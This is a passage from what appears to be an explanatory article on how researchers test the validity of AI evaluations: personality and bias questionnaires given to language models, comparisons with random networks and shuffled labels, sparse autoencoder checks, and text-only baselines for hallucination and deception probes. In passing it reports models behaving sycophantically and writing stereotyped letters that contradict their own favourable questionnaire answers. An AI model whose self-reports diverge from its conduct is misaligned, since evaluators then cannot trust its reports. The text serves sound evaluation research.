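| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

For neuroticism, the bias share calculated from these correlations was 9% in people and 84% in models. Across the five traits, it was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Five of the models had given the same answer to every item, but leaving them out didn't change the sign of any correlation. Models often mishandle negation, which is common in reverse items, but using only reverse items without negation hardly changed the correlations.

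The percentages describe differences between models. If developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable, bias would account for nearly all the differences even if the test measured that shared agreeableness well. But the models' estimates for all five traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, which a strong shared personality would not produce.

### How bias produces a high alpha

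If four forward items correlate 0.6 with one another only because some models choose high answers and others low ones, alpha is 2.4/2.8 = 0.86, which most researchers would accept as good. Suppose two reverse items replace two of the forward ones, and the models keep the same answering habits. After reverse scoring, the two forward items still correlate 0.6 with each other, as do the two reverse items, but each of the four forward–reverse pairs correlates −0.6. The average over the six pairs is −0.2, and alpha falls to −0.8/0.4 = −2.0.

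Real tests showed a less extreme version of this. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero and some alphas were negative. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. The pattern persisted under ten ways of presenting the questions and reading the answers.

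The biases were also stable within each model, so running a test again wouldn't expose them. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so a general tendency to agree probably doesn't explain the biases. Among open models, size made little difference. The ten commercial models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about commercial systems.

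Yes-or-no questions need the same kind of balance. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". It therefore calculates accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and reports the lower figure. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0%, whereas averaging the two figures would give it 50%.

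### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

A test can also agree with related tests and still misrepresent how a model behaves. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They checked reliability by rewording the items, reversing the answer options and changing the prompt's final colon to a question mark.

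When the questions were reworded, most models answered about as consistently as 150 people who answered both versions. Changing the punctuation usually left at least 75% of answers the same. Reversing the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, where choosing randomly among the six options would have kept about 17%. Jung and colleagues rate the overall reliability as moderate.

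The first validity check went well. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as people do (a rank correlation of 0.47). Respect for authority correlated 0.43 with "benevolent" sexism, the view that women need men's protection, and concern for fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. A general preference for high answers might explain part of the correlation with authority, but it would tend to weaken the negative correlation.

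The second check compared the scores with how the models behaved when asked to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. None of the tests predicted this behaviour well. The correlations were weak or negative, and for sexism and racism the models with the worst behaviour tended to have the best test scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women contained many stereotypical words such as "warm".

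One possible reason is that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training while a request for a letter does not. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each construct, and counting stereotypical words is an imperfect measure of sexism. Even so, a company that chose a model by its questionnaire score could easily have picked one that wrote more biased letters.

### Measurement invariance and tests made for AI

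Most of these questionnaires come from research on people, so they may not measure the same thing in a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Their main argument rests on measurement invariance, the requirement that a test work the same way in every group it compares. Respondents with the same level of a trait must have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Agreeing with "I like to go to parties" may be a good sign of extraversion in adults, but a language model has never been to a party, so its answer could depend on something other than extraversion.

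Researchers often check invariance with a simple model of each item:

X = a + λξ + ε,

where X is the answer, ξ is the trait and a is a constant. The loading λ shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. When X and ξ are standardised, λ² is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Sühr and colleagues take an item about being inventive, which belongs to a scale for open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people its loading was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation. In 100 runs of GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6%.

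This example illustrates the method but doesn't settle the question. All 100 runs came from GPT-4, so the loading describes how that model's answers varied from run to run, not how models differ. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether a language model should count as an individual or a population, and that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be.

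Their objection to comparing averages is stronger. On a 1–5 scale, people's average scores for the Big Five are often near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every item also ends up near the middle once its reverse items are scored. We would therefore expect a model that ignores the questions to produce a "human-like" personality profile.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should build tests around properties that distinguish AI systems. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built such a test from 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding needless disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales with alphas of at least 0.93, and scores from separate sets of runs correlated at 0.965 or higher.

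The test did excellently on every internal check, but its scores correlated only 0.09 on average with ratings by 151 people who read the models' replies to ordinary requests (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average for guardedness. Unreliable ratings can't fully explain the gap, because the human ratings correlated 0.51 with those of judge models. Only the verbosity scale correlated moderately with the human ratings, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that figure is uncertain. Writing items for AI removes one objection to a test, but researchers still need evidence that its scores are meaningful.

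### Evidence that personality scores can be valid

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the best case for using human personality tests on models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. To create variation, they simulated 1,250 respondents for each model by combining 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options.

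Training models to follow instructions made their scores much more consistent. For the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM without such training, alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, and the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated 0.05 on average. With the training, reliability was in the mid to high 0.90s and the average correlation was 0.87. Larger instruction-trained models generally did better, with the correlation reaching 0.90 for the largest PaLM and GPT-4o. Scores for the same trait correlated much more strongly than scores for different traits. When the researchers told models to be, for example, extremely talkative, the scores changed as intended, and so did the social media posts that some of the models wrote.

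Response bias is an unlikely explanation for these results. In the longer questionnaire, 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so a tendency to give high or low answers would have lowered alpha. The good models must have responded to the content of the items.

But the study measured variation between characters that one model was playing, while Meyer and colleagues measured variation between models with no assigned character. An actor can play a shy person and an outgoing one, and a good questionnaire will distinguish the two roles without revealing the actor's own personality. Jung and colleagues raise the related concern that the results may depend on which biographies the researchers chose. Most of the outside measures that Serapio-García and colleagues used to check the scores were also questionnaires, answered in the same assigned roles.

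Later evidence on behaviour is less favourable. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that Big Five scores had almost no relationship with how 11 models behaved in tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Answers to questions about the specific behaviour predicted it much better, with an average correlation of 0.40, but only when the model gave them in the same conversation as the task. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy. Assigning the models a character made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

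In *LLMs Aren’t Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared the published evidence with six defining features of personality, including stability over time and consistency across situations, and concluded that models fully meet none of them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, accepts that the scores of simulated characters can be reliable and valid, but notes that prompts can easily change these personalities. Such scores can help a developer check whether an instruction to sound cheerful worked. An evaluator who wants to describe the chatbot itself should test it with the instructions its users will encounter, and report the forward and reverse means separately.

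## Comparing the score with random networks and shuffled labels

A score can be repeatable and respond to the content of its inputs, yet be just as high in a system that lacks the property it is named after. In that case, a high score is not evidence of the property. Researchers check for this by computing the score on a null model, a version of the system or the data from which they have removed the property.

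### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, describes the best-known case. In 2009 the researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the software tests each one for a change in signal while the photographs are on display. Each test gives a p-value, the chance that noise alone would produce a change at least that strong. The researchers counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity met this apparently strict threshold, as did a smaller cluster in its spinal column.

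The number of tests explains this. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so at that threshold noise alone should make about 130 of them look active. Likewise, testing 1,000 units of pure noise for a correlation with deception at the usual threshold of 0.05 should give about 50 hits. The layers of Llama-3.1-8B output 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers at every token, about as many as a scan has voxels. Even if none of them were related to deception, testing each at 0.05 would give more than 6,500 hits.

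The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 units, a threshold of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 keeps the chance of any false hit to at most 5%. The correction can discard real effects, so many researchers prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last rank i whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/1,000, and accept every result up to that rank. To accept 20 hits out of 1,000 tests, for example, the 20th smallest p-value has to be 0.001 or less.

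No active voxels remained in the salmon when Bennett and colleagues limited either kind of error to 5%, or even when they relaxed the limit to 25%. Only 74% of the relevant articles that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests.

Bennett and colleagues distinguish this from the problem of selecting the strongest result and then reporting its strength from the same data. Suppose a researcher tests a score that is unrelated to the labels on 40 positive and 40 negative texts. Its AUROC will vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.065, and the best of 32 independent scores like this would average about 0.63. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so choosing the best layer inflates the AUROC by less than this, but anyone who reports a score "at the best layer" should still choose the layer on one set of texts and report the score on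 another. Aiersilan's 0.998 is far too high for this kind of luck to explain.

### What random weights leave in place

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to language models. The researchers gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations for each sentence and looked for correlations between these averages and whether the review was positive. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 0.05 level. According to the paper, correcting for multiple tests would remove them. However, a probe fitted to the same activations also did better than guessing.

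The probe can succeed on a random network because the average activations still contain some information about which words were in the sentence. Each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. "Terrible" has the same embedding every time, even if the numbers were chosen at random, and the random layers transform it in a consistent way. A probe can therefore learn that sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative. Correcting for multiple tests won't remove this effect, because the information really is in the activations, but it comes from the text rather than from the network's training.

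To find out what training added, researchers fit the same probe to a trained network and to randomised copies of it. They usually replace each set of weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance, because the scale of the weights controls how much each layer adds to the residual stream. If the random weights were much too small, the layers would add almost nothing to it, and the comparison would be unfair.

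The check comes from research on image classifiers. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. Some of the maps still looked plausible after the team erased everything the network had learned by randomising its weights, so those maps can't explain what it learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three comparisons of this kind, with mixed results. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. In the third test, probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The trained embeddings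 already contained a lot of geographic information, so the researchers kept them and randomised only the layers. By the final layers, the trained model did much better than this baseline, which shows that a real finding can pass the test. BERT may still represent sentiment, despite the first result. Averaging over a whole sentence suits a method that only detects words, and sentences like "not terrible at all" might have separated the trained network from the randomised ones.

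The null model should match the claim. A random network shows what the architecture and the text achieve without training. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights shows what the trained later layers add. A copy of the network saved early in training shows whether the property developed later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations, which preserves the distances and angles between them. A refitted linear probe would do about as well after the rotation as before, so this baseline is useful only for claims about particular neurons.

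### A random network's coherence

Suppose someone had really computed the consultant's "coherence index" of 0.87, by averaging the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the previous layer's. A rough calculation gives the index for an untrained network.

In thousands of dimensions, two random lists of numbers are almost exactly at right angles. Suppose that each of 32 layers adds to the residual stream a random list of the same magnitude as the initial embedding. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total after ℓ layers has √(ℓ + 1) times the initial magnitude, and

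cos(h(ℓ−1), h(ℓ)) = √(ℓ/(ℓ + 1)).

This is 0.71 for the first layer and 0.98 for the last. The average over all 32 is 0.95, so the random network scores higher than the consultant's result. A real randomised network would give a somewhat different figure, because its layers don't all add lists of the same magnitude, but the index would clearly reflect how the residual stream works more than anything a person would call coherence.

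### Shuffled labels and the permutation test

Shuffling the labels is cheaper than randomising the network, since the activations stay the same. The researcher first fits the probe and records its score on held-out texts. Then they assign the labels to the texts at random, fit a new probe to the shuffled labels, record its score on the held-out texts, and repeat the procedure many times. The p-value is

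p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.74, and 6 of 999 shuffles of the labels give 0.74 or more. Then p = (6 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.007. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. With fewer shuffles, the lowest possible p is higher. With 20, it is 1/21, or about 0.048.

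A researcher who tries all 32 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value below about 0.0016, which takes at least 639 shuffles. It is often better to compute the scores for all 32 layers after each shuffle, keep only the highest, and compare the real best score with these highest scores. This accounts for the choice of layer, because the scores from the shuffles were chosen the same way.

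Each shuffle has to repeat the whole procedure, including the fitting, and should preserve the structure of the data. HaluEval has a correct and a hallucinated answer for each question, so a fair shuffle swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. Shuffling labels across the whole set would give some questions two "correct" answers, which never happens in the real data.

A small p-value shows that the activations are related to the labels, but a random network's activations are related to them too. The probe on the random BERT could pass the shuffle test by detecting the word "terrible". To compare the score with random networks, the researcher can use the same formula with scores from random networks in place of scores from shuffles. Neither test rules out surface cues in the texts, such as a difference in length. Checking for those requires a baseline computed from the texts alone.

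### Control tasks

A large probe can also learn much of the task itself. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe learns this way. If the probe's real task is to predict parts of speech from activations, the researcher creates a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "bank" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a pronoun. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that does well on the control task must have memorised which label goes with which word. Shuffling the labels separately for every occurrence wouldn't reveal this memorisation, because there would be nothing consistent to memorise.

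Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. For example, if a linear probe scores 95% on real parts of speech and 70% on the control task, its selectivity is 25 points. A larger probe that scores 97% and 92% has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its extra accuracy is poor evidence about the network. The method suits properties of individual words, but it is harder to apply to a property such as deception, which belongs to a whole statement and its circumstances.

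### Trained and randomised Pythia models

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so researchers evaluate them with other scores. One of the most common, automatic interpretability, tests whether a language model's explanation of a feature is accurate. In one version, software highlights tokens in texts that weren't used to write the explanation. Only some of these tokens activated the feature, and a language model has to identify them using the explanation. If it usually can, the explanation is accurate and the feature counts as interpretable.

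Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this score on Pythia open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five variants of each model.

| Variant | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
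| Randomised throughout | Random, on the trained scale | Random, on the trained scale |
| Randomised layers | Random, on the trained scale | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers each time a token appears |

In the noise control, "terrible" gets a different embedding each time it appears, so nothing in the activations can consistently correspond to the word. Heap and colleagues expected the control's features to be impossible to explain, and its AUROC was indeed close to 0.5. But in Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained network and the three random variants overlapped, so features from networks that had learned nothing were about as "interpretable" as those from the trained one. Measures of how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar too. Training the SAEs on more data or changing their dictionary size did not change the pattern.

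The features themselves were less alike. One feature in a fully randomised network was active on the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only this label might think the feature represented an abstract concept of ownership. A feature in the trained network, by contrast, was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

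Heap and colleagues captured part of this difference by measuring how a feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the same entropy formula as for output probabilities. A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained network, the average entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy isn't a good sign by itself, since the noise control had the highest entropy and the worst explanations. But only the trained network had features that were active on many tokens and still matched their explanations. An evaluator could report the share of such features instead of an average interpretability score, although Heap and colleagues describe entropy as only an indirect measure of abstractness.

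### Structure from the input

One reply to these results is that a random network isn't an empty one. It has real structure from its input, and an SAE may describe that structure correctly. A simplified calculation by Heap and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active features,

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ,

with most of the a's equal to zero. Multiplying by any matrix W, including a random one, gives

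Wh = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂) + … + aₘ(Wdₘ).

The directions have changed, but each input still has the same few active features, with the same strengths. Real layers also contain steps other than matrix multiplication. In small experiments, passing data through a random two-layer network kept or even increased the sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results for Pythia.

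On this view, the high scores for random networks are correct. There is a "Stark" feature, and people can understand it. But the scores don't support a claim about learning. If a safety report cites an average interpretability score as evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses to reason, the comparison with random networks undermines that argument, whatever the individual features are.

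Heap and colleagues found little gap between trained and random networks, but earlier studies they cite found a clear one. In a 2023 study, the same kind of score clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks. In a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The chess result makes sense because a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, depends on the position of several pieces, and a random network is unlikely to represent it in a simple way. A feature that detects a single word is easier to explain because the word already has a meaning. Model size also mattered, as the random variants of the smallest Pythia models scored lower relative to the trained model than those of the largest. Whether a score can tell a trained network from a random one therefore depends on the model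 and the data, so evaluators need to run the comparison on the model and data they are using.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The three baselines were:

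- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that decide which inputs activate a feature are random, while the activation thresholds and the directions train as usual.

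They trained these and ordinary SAEs on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared them on standard measures. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept such as a text's sentiment. For causal editing, they transfer feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French.

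The paper's headline figures are 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline figures come from different baselines, so they don't show that any single partly random SAE nearly matches ordinary SAEs on all three measures. The table shows results for BatchTopK, one of the SAE designs, at layer 12.

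| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to the ordinary SAE on probing but did much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, which the ordinary SAE beats by 0.22 and the frozen decoder by 0.19. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is hardly better.

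Across three layers of two language models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though often by a small margin. These small margins are a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as proof. An SAE with completely random directions scored 0.69 on probing, which would not look suspicious on its own. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary helps, because some of its 73,728 features will match a concept by chance, as some of the salmon's voxels did.

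The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker baseline than it appears. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is at right angles to r and training can choose it freely. The direction d can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting point is less than one in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a close match but leaves room for a partial one. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine similarity of up to about 0.31 with a real feature. Probing fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, both still well above 0.5. The fully frozen decoder avoids the objection altogether, so its probing score is the more convincing result.

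### Known features in synthetic data

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from a known list of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of total and active features, then looked for the SAE direction closest to each true direction.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The SAEs could still explain 71% of the variance largely because the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the activity. An SAE can reconstruct most of the data from these features and approximate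 the rest with directions that match none of the true features.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. The result therefore isn't a general limit on SAEs. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions also came close to the ordinary one. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike many concepts in language, so the 7% to 9% shouldn't be read as an estimate for real models. Explained variance alone still can't show that an SAE has found the true features in real models, because it failed to show this even when the true features were known.

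### When a metric fails

A metric may also fail to separate trained from random because it is too noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same SAE on Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. From the spread, Chanin calculated the smallest difference between two single evaluations that is unlikely to be noise, which was 0.016 for automatic interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one feature. By this standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability between ordinary and partly random SAEs is probably real, but the 0.03 gap in probing could be noise. The comparison is rough because Korznikov and colleagues used other SAEs and a somewhat different interpretability test, and because retraining an SAE adds further variation.

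Chanin also compared SAEs with earlier versions of themselves, which makes a good null model because an SAE should improve as it trains. At some settings, scores on two of the six metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, got worse during training, so a developer who relied on them would have preferred the SAE that had learned less. Both metrics are meant to measure whether removing a few features removes one concept and leaves others alone. The most reliable metric was a variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it did not reliably distinguish small variations of the same SAE design.

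These failures concern average scores, which are weak evidence about any one feature. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs on trained networks find nothing more than SAEs on random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Someone who wants to use a particular feature can compare it with random features from the same dictionary.

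*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* examines a small network that forecasts a quantity in options trading. The usual checks found five groups of features that seemed to represent meaningful concepts and recurred across random seeds. The researchers then altered individual features and compared the effect on the forecast with that of altering randomly chosen features. Features representing how far an option's strike price is from the market price had 4.49 times the effect of the random ones. When altered one at a time, features in the other four groups had no more effect than the random ones.

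## Ruling out surface cues in the test material

A probe can do much better on a trained network than on randomised copies of it and still track only the wording, length or layout of the test items, because training makes a network good at representing these features. Suppose every deceptive text in a test set comes from a chat and every honest one from an encyclopedia. A trained network will represent the difference between chats and encyclopedia entries very clearly, so a "deception" probe that reads this difference can have an AUROC close to 1, but it would fail on a deceptive encyclopedia entry.

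Even a modest difference between the classes can produce a respectable score. Suppose deceptive answers average 120 words and honest ones 100, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. If the lengths follow a bell curve,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Here d = 1, so counting words gives an AUROC of 0.76.

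### Building a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline scores the test texts without running the model. Researchers train it on the same items as the probe and test it on the same held-out items. *Represented but misread* (2026) and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) together use most of the common kinds of text-only baseline.

| Baseline | What it uses | Cues it can detect |
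|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters | Longer or shorter texts |
| Surface statistics | Sentence length, punctuation, variety of words | Style |
| Words and word pairs | Weighted counts | Vocabulary and stock phrases |
| Character sequences | Weighted counts of runs of 2 to 5 characters | Word endings, symbols and layout |
| Averaged embeddings | The model's list of numbers for each token, before the first layer | Word meanings without context |

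The last one uses numbers from the model, so it isn't strictly text-only, but it shows how much information is available before any layer runs.

The weighted counts usually follow a scheme called TF-IDF. In its simplest form, a word's weight in a text is the number of times it occurs there multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in 10 of 1,000 texts gets a weight of about 4.6 for each occurrence, while one that appears in every text gets 0. A simple classifier then learns which weights go with which label.

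Related items need to stay together in either the training set or the test set. If five versions of one question are split between the two, the baseline and the probe can each succeed by recognising the question. *Represented but misread* avoids this by holding out whole groups of texts from the same source. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* adds a harder test by training every probe and text classifier on 450 prompts from one collection and scoring them on 2,474 prompts from others.

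When a surface-cue baseline matches the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence that it detects anything beyond those cues. The match doesn't prove that the probe uses them, because the probe and the baseline can be equally accurate for different reasons. Beating a baseline that counts how often each word appears is only a limited test, because those counts miss any cue that depends on word order. For example, they are identical for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog".

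### Matching the classes and retraining

If a baseline does well, researchers can change the material so that the cue no longer correlates with the label. To control for length, they can sort the texts into narrow length bands and keep equal numbers from both classes in each band. For wording, they can write pairs of texts that differ only in the property they want to measure. For layout, they can include formats such as multiple-choice questions and casual messages in both classes.

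Testing the original probe on the new material shows whether it relied on the cue. To find out whether the activations contain anything else that separates the classes, researchers can retrain a probe on the new material. If the original probe fails but the retrained one succeeds, the activations did contain something to measure, and the original probe measured it poorly. The retrained probe should then be tested on texts in a format absent from its training data, since matching removes only the cues that somebody thought of.

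### Twenty-two hallucination detectors

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined how much surface cues contribute to published results on hallucination detection. They ran 22 detectors on six collections of questions and answers, using Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested 11 other models, but only with four of the detectors on two of the collections.

Four of the collections, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, supply ready-made answers. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the prompts in these four contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model wrote the answers freely. Human experts then labeled the RAGTruth answers, and an automated judge labeled the HaluBench answers.

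Their text baseline is the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF weights of the hallucinated and reference answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the HaluEval benchmark, where Aiersilan's probe scored 0.998. However, the formula as printed compares the two answers in a pair with each other, which gives both the same value, so it can't rank one above the other. The software presumably compares each answer with the reference, but then the baseline relies on already having the correct answer, and a correct answer copied from the reference automatically scores 1. A classifier given only the answers would be a fairer baseline, for Aiersilan's probe too.

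An experiment with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT probe is better evidence of a problem with HaluEval. DRIFT averages the answer's activations at each of four upper layers and feeds the differences between those averages to a linear classifier. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. Some of the drop may be because the new answers are harder to label or contain subtler errors, but a detector for real use has to handle such answers too.

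The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is a linear probe from 2023 that reads a single layer at the last token, and INSIDE is the method that computes the EigenScore.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
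| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established detectors are close to chance on freely generated answers, with SAPLMA and DRIFT the consistent exceptions, and that nothing beats chance on RAGTruth. The results in their full table are more mixed. They write that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table gives 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much the activations differ between ten sampled answers. On HaluBench, four detectors besides SAPLMA and the versions of DRIFT scored at least 0.80. One of the paper's diagrams puts the text baseline at about 0.50 on freely generated answers, but the table gives it 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than any detector that didn't use labels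 scored there.

The HaluBench result for the two probes still looks solid. Both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, about 0.14 above the text baseline. DRIFT's designers had an interest in its success, but SAPLMA is somebody else's method and did just as well. So did a version of DRIFT without the differences between layers, which suggests that the upper layers matter more than DRIFT's design. The case is much weaker on TruthfulQA, where DRIFT averaged 0.67 across the 12 models, slightly below the text baseline's 0.69.

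One of their checks adds almost no evidence. For the highest scores, they shuffled the test labels 30 times and reported the average AUROC, which was about 0.50. After shuffling, the average is close to 0.50 for any detector, good or bad, and a permutation test with only 30 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/31, or about 0.032.

The paper also leaves unclear whose hallucinations the probes detect. It gives one set of HaluBench labels, 250 of each kind, for all 12 models. If each model had written its own answers, the numbers of right and wrong answers would have differed between models, so the models probably processed the same stored answers. The 0.91 would then have the same limitation as Aiersilan's 0.998.

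### Answer length as a rival detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares hallucination detectors with an even simpler baseline, the length of the answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three standard datasets, and GPT-4o mini judged which answers were wrong. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

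| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
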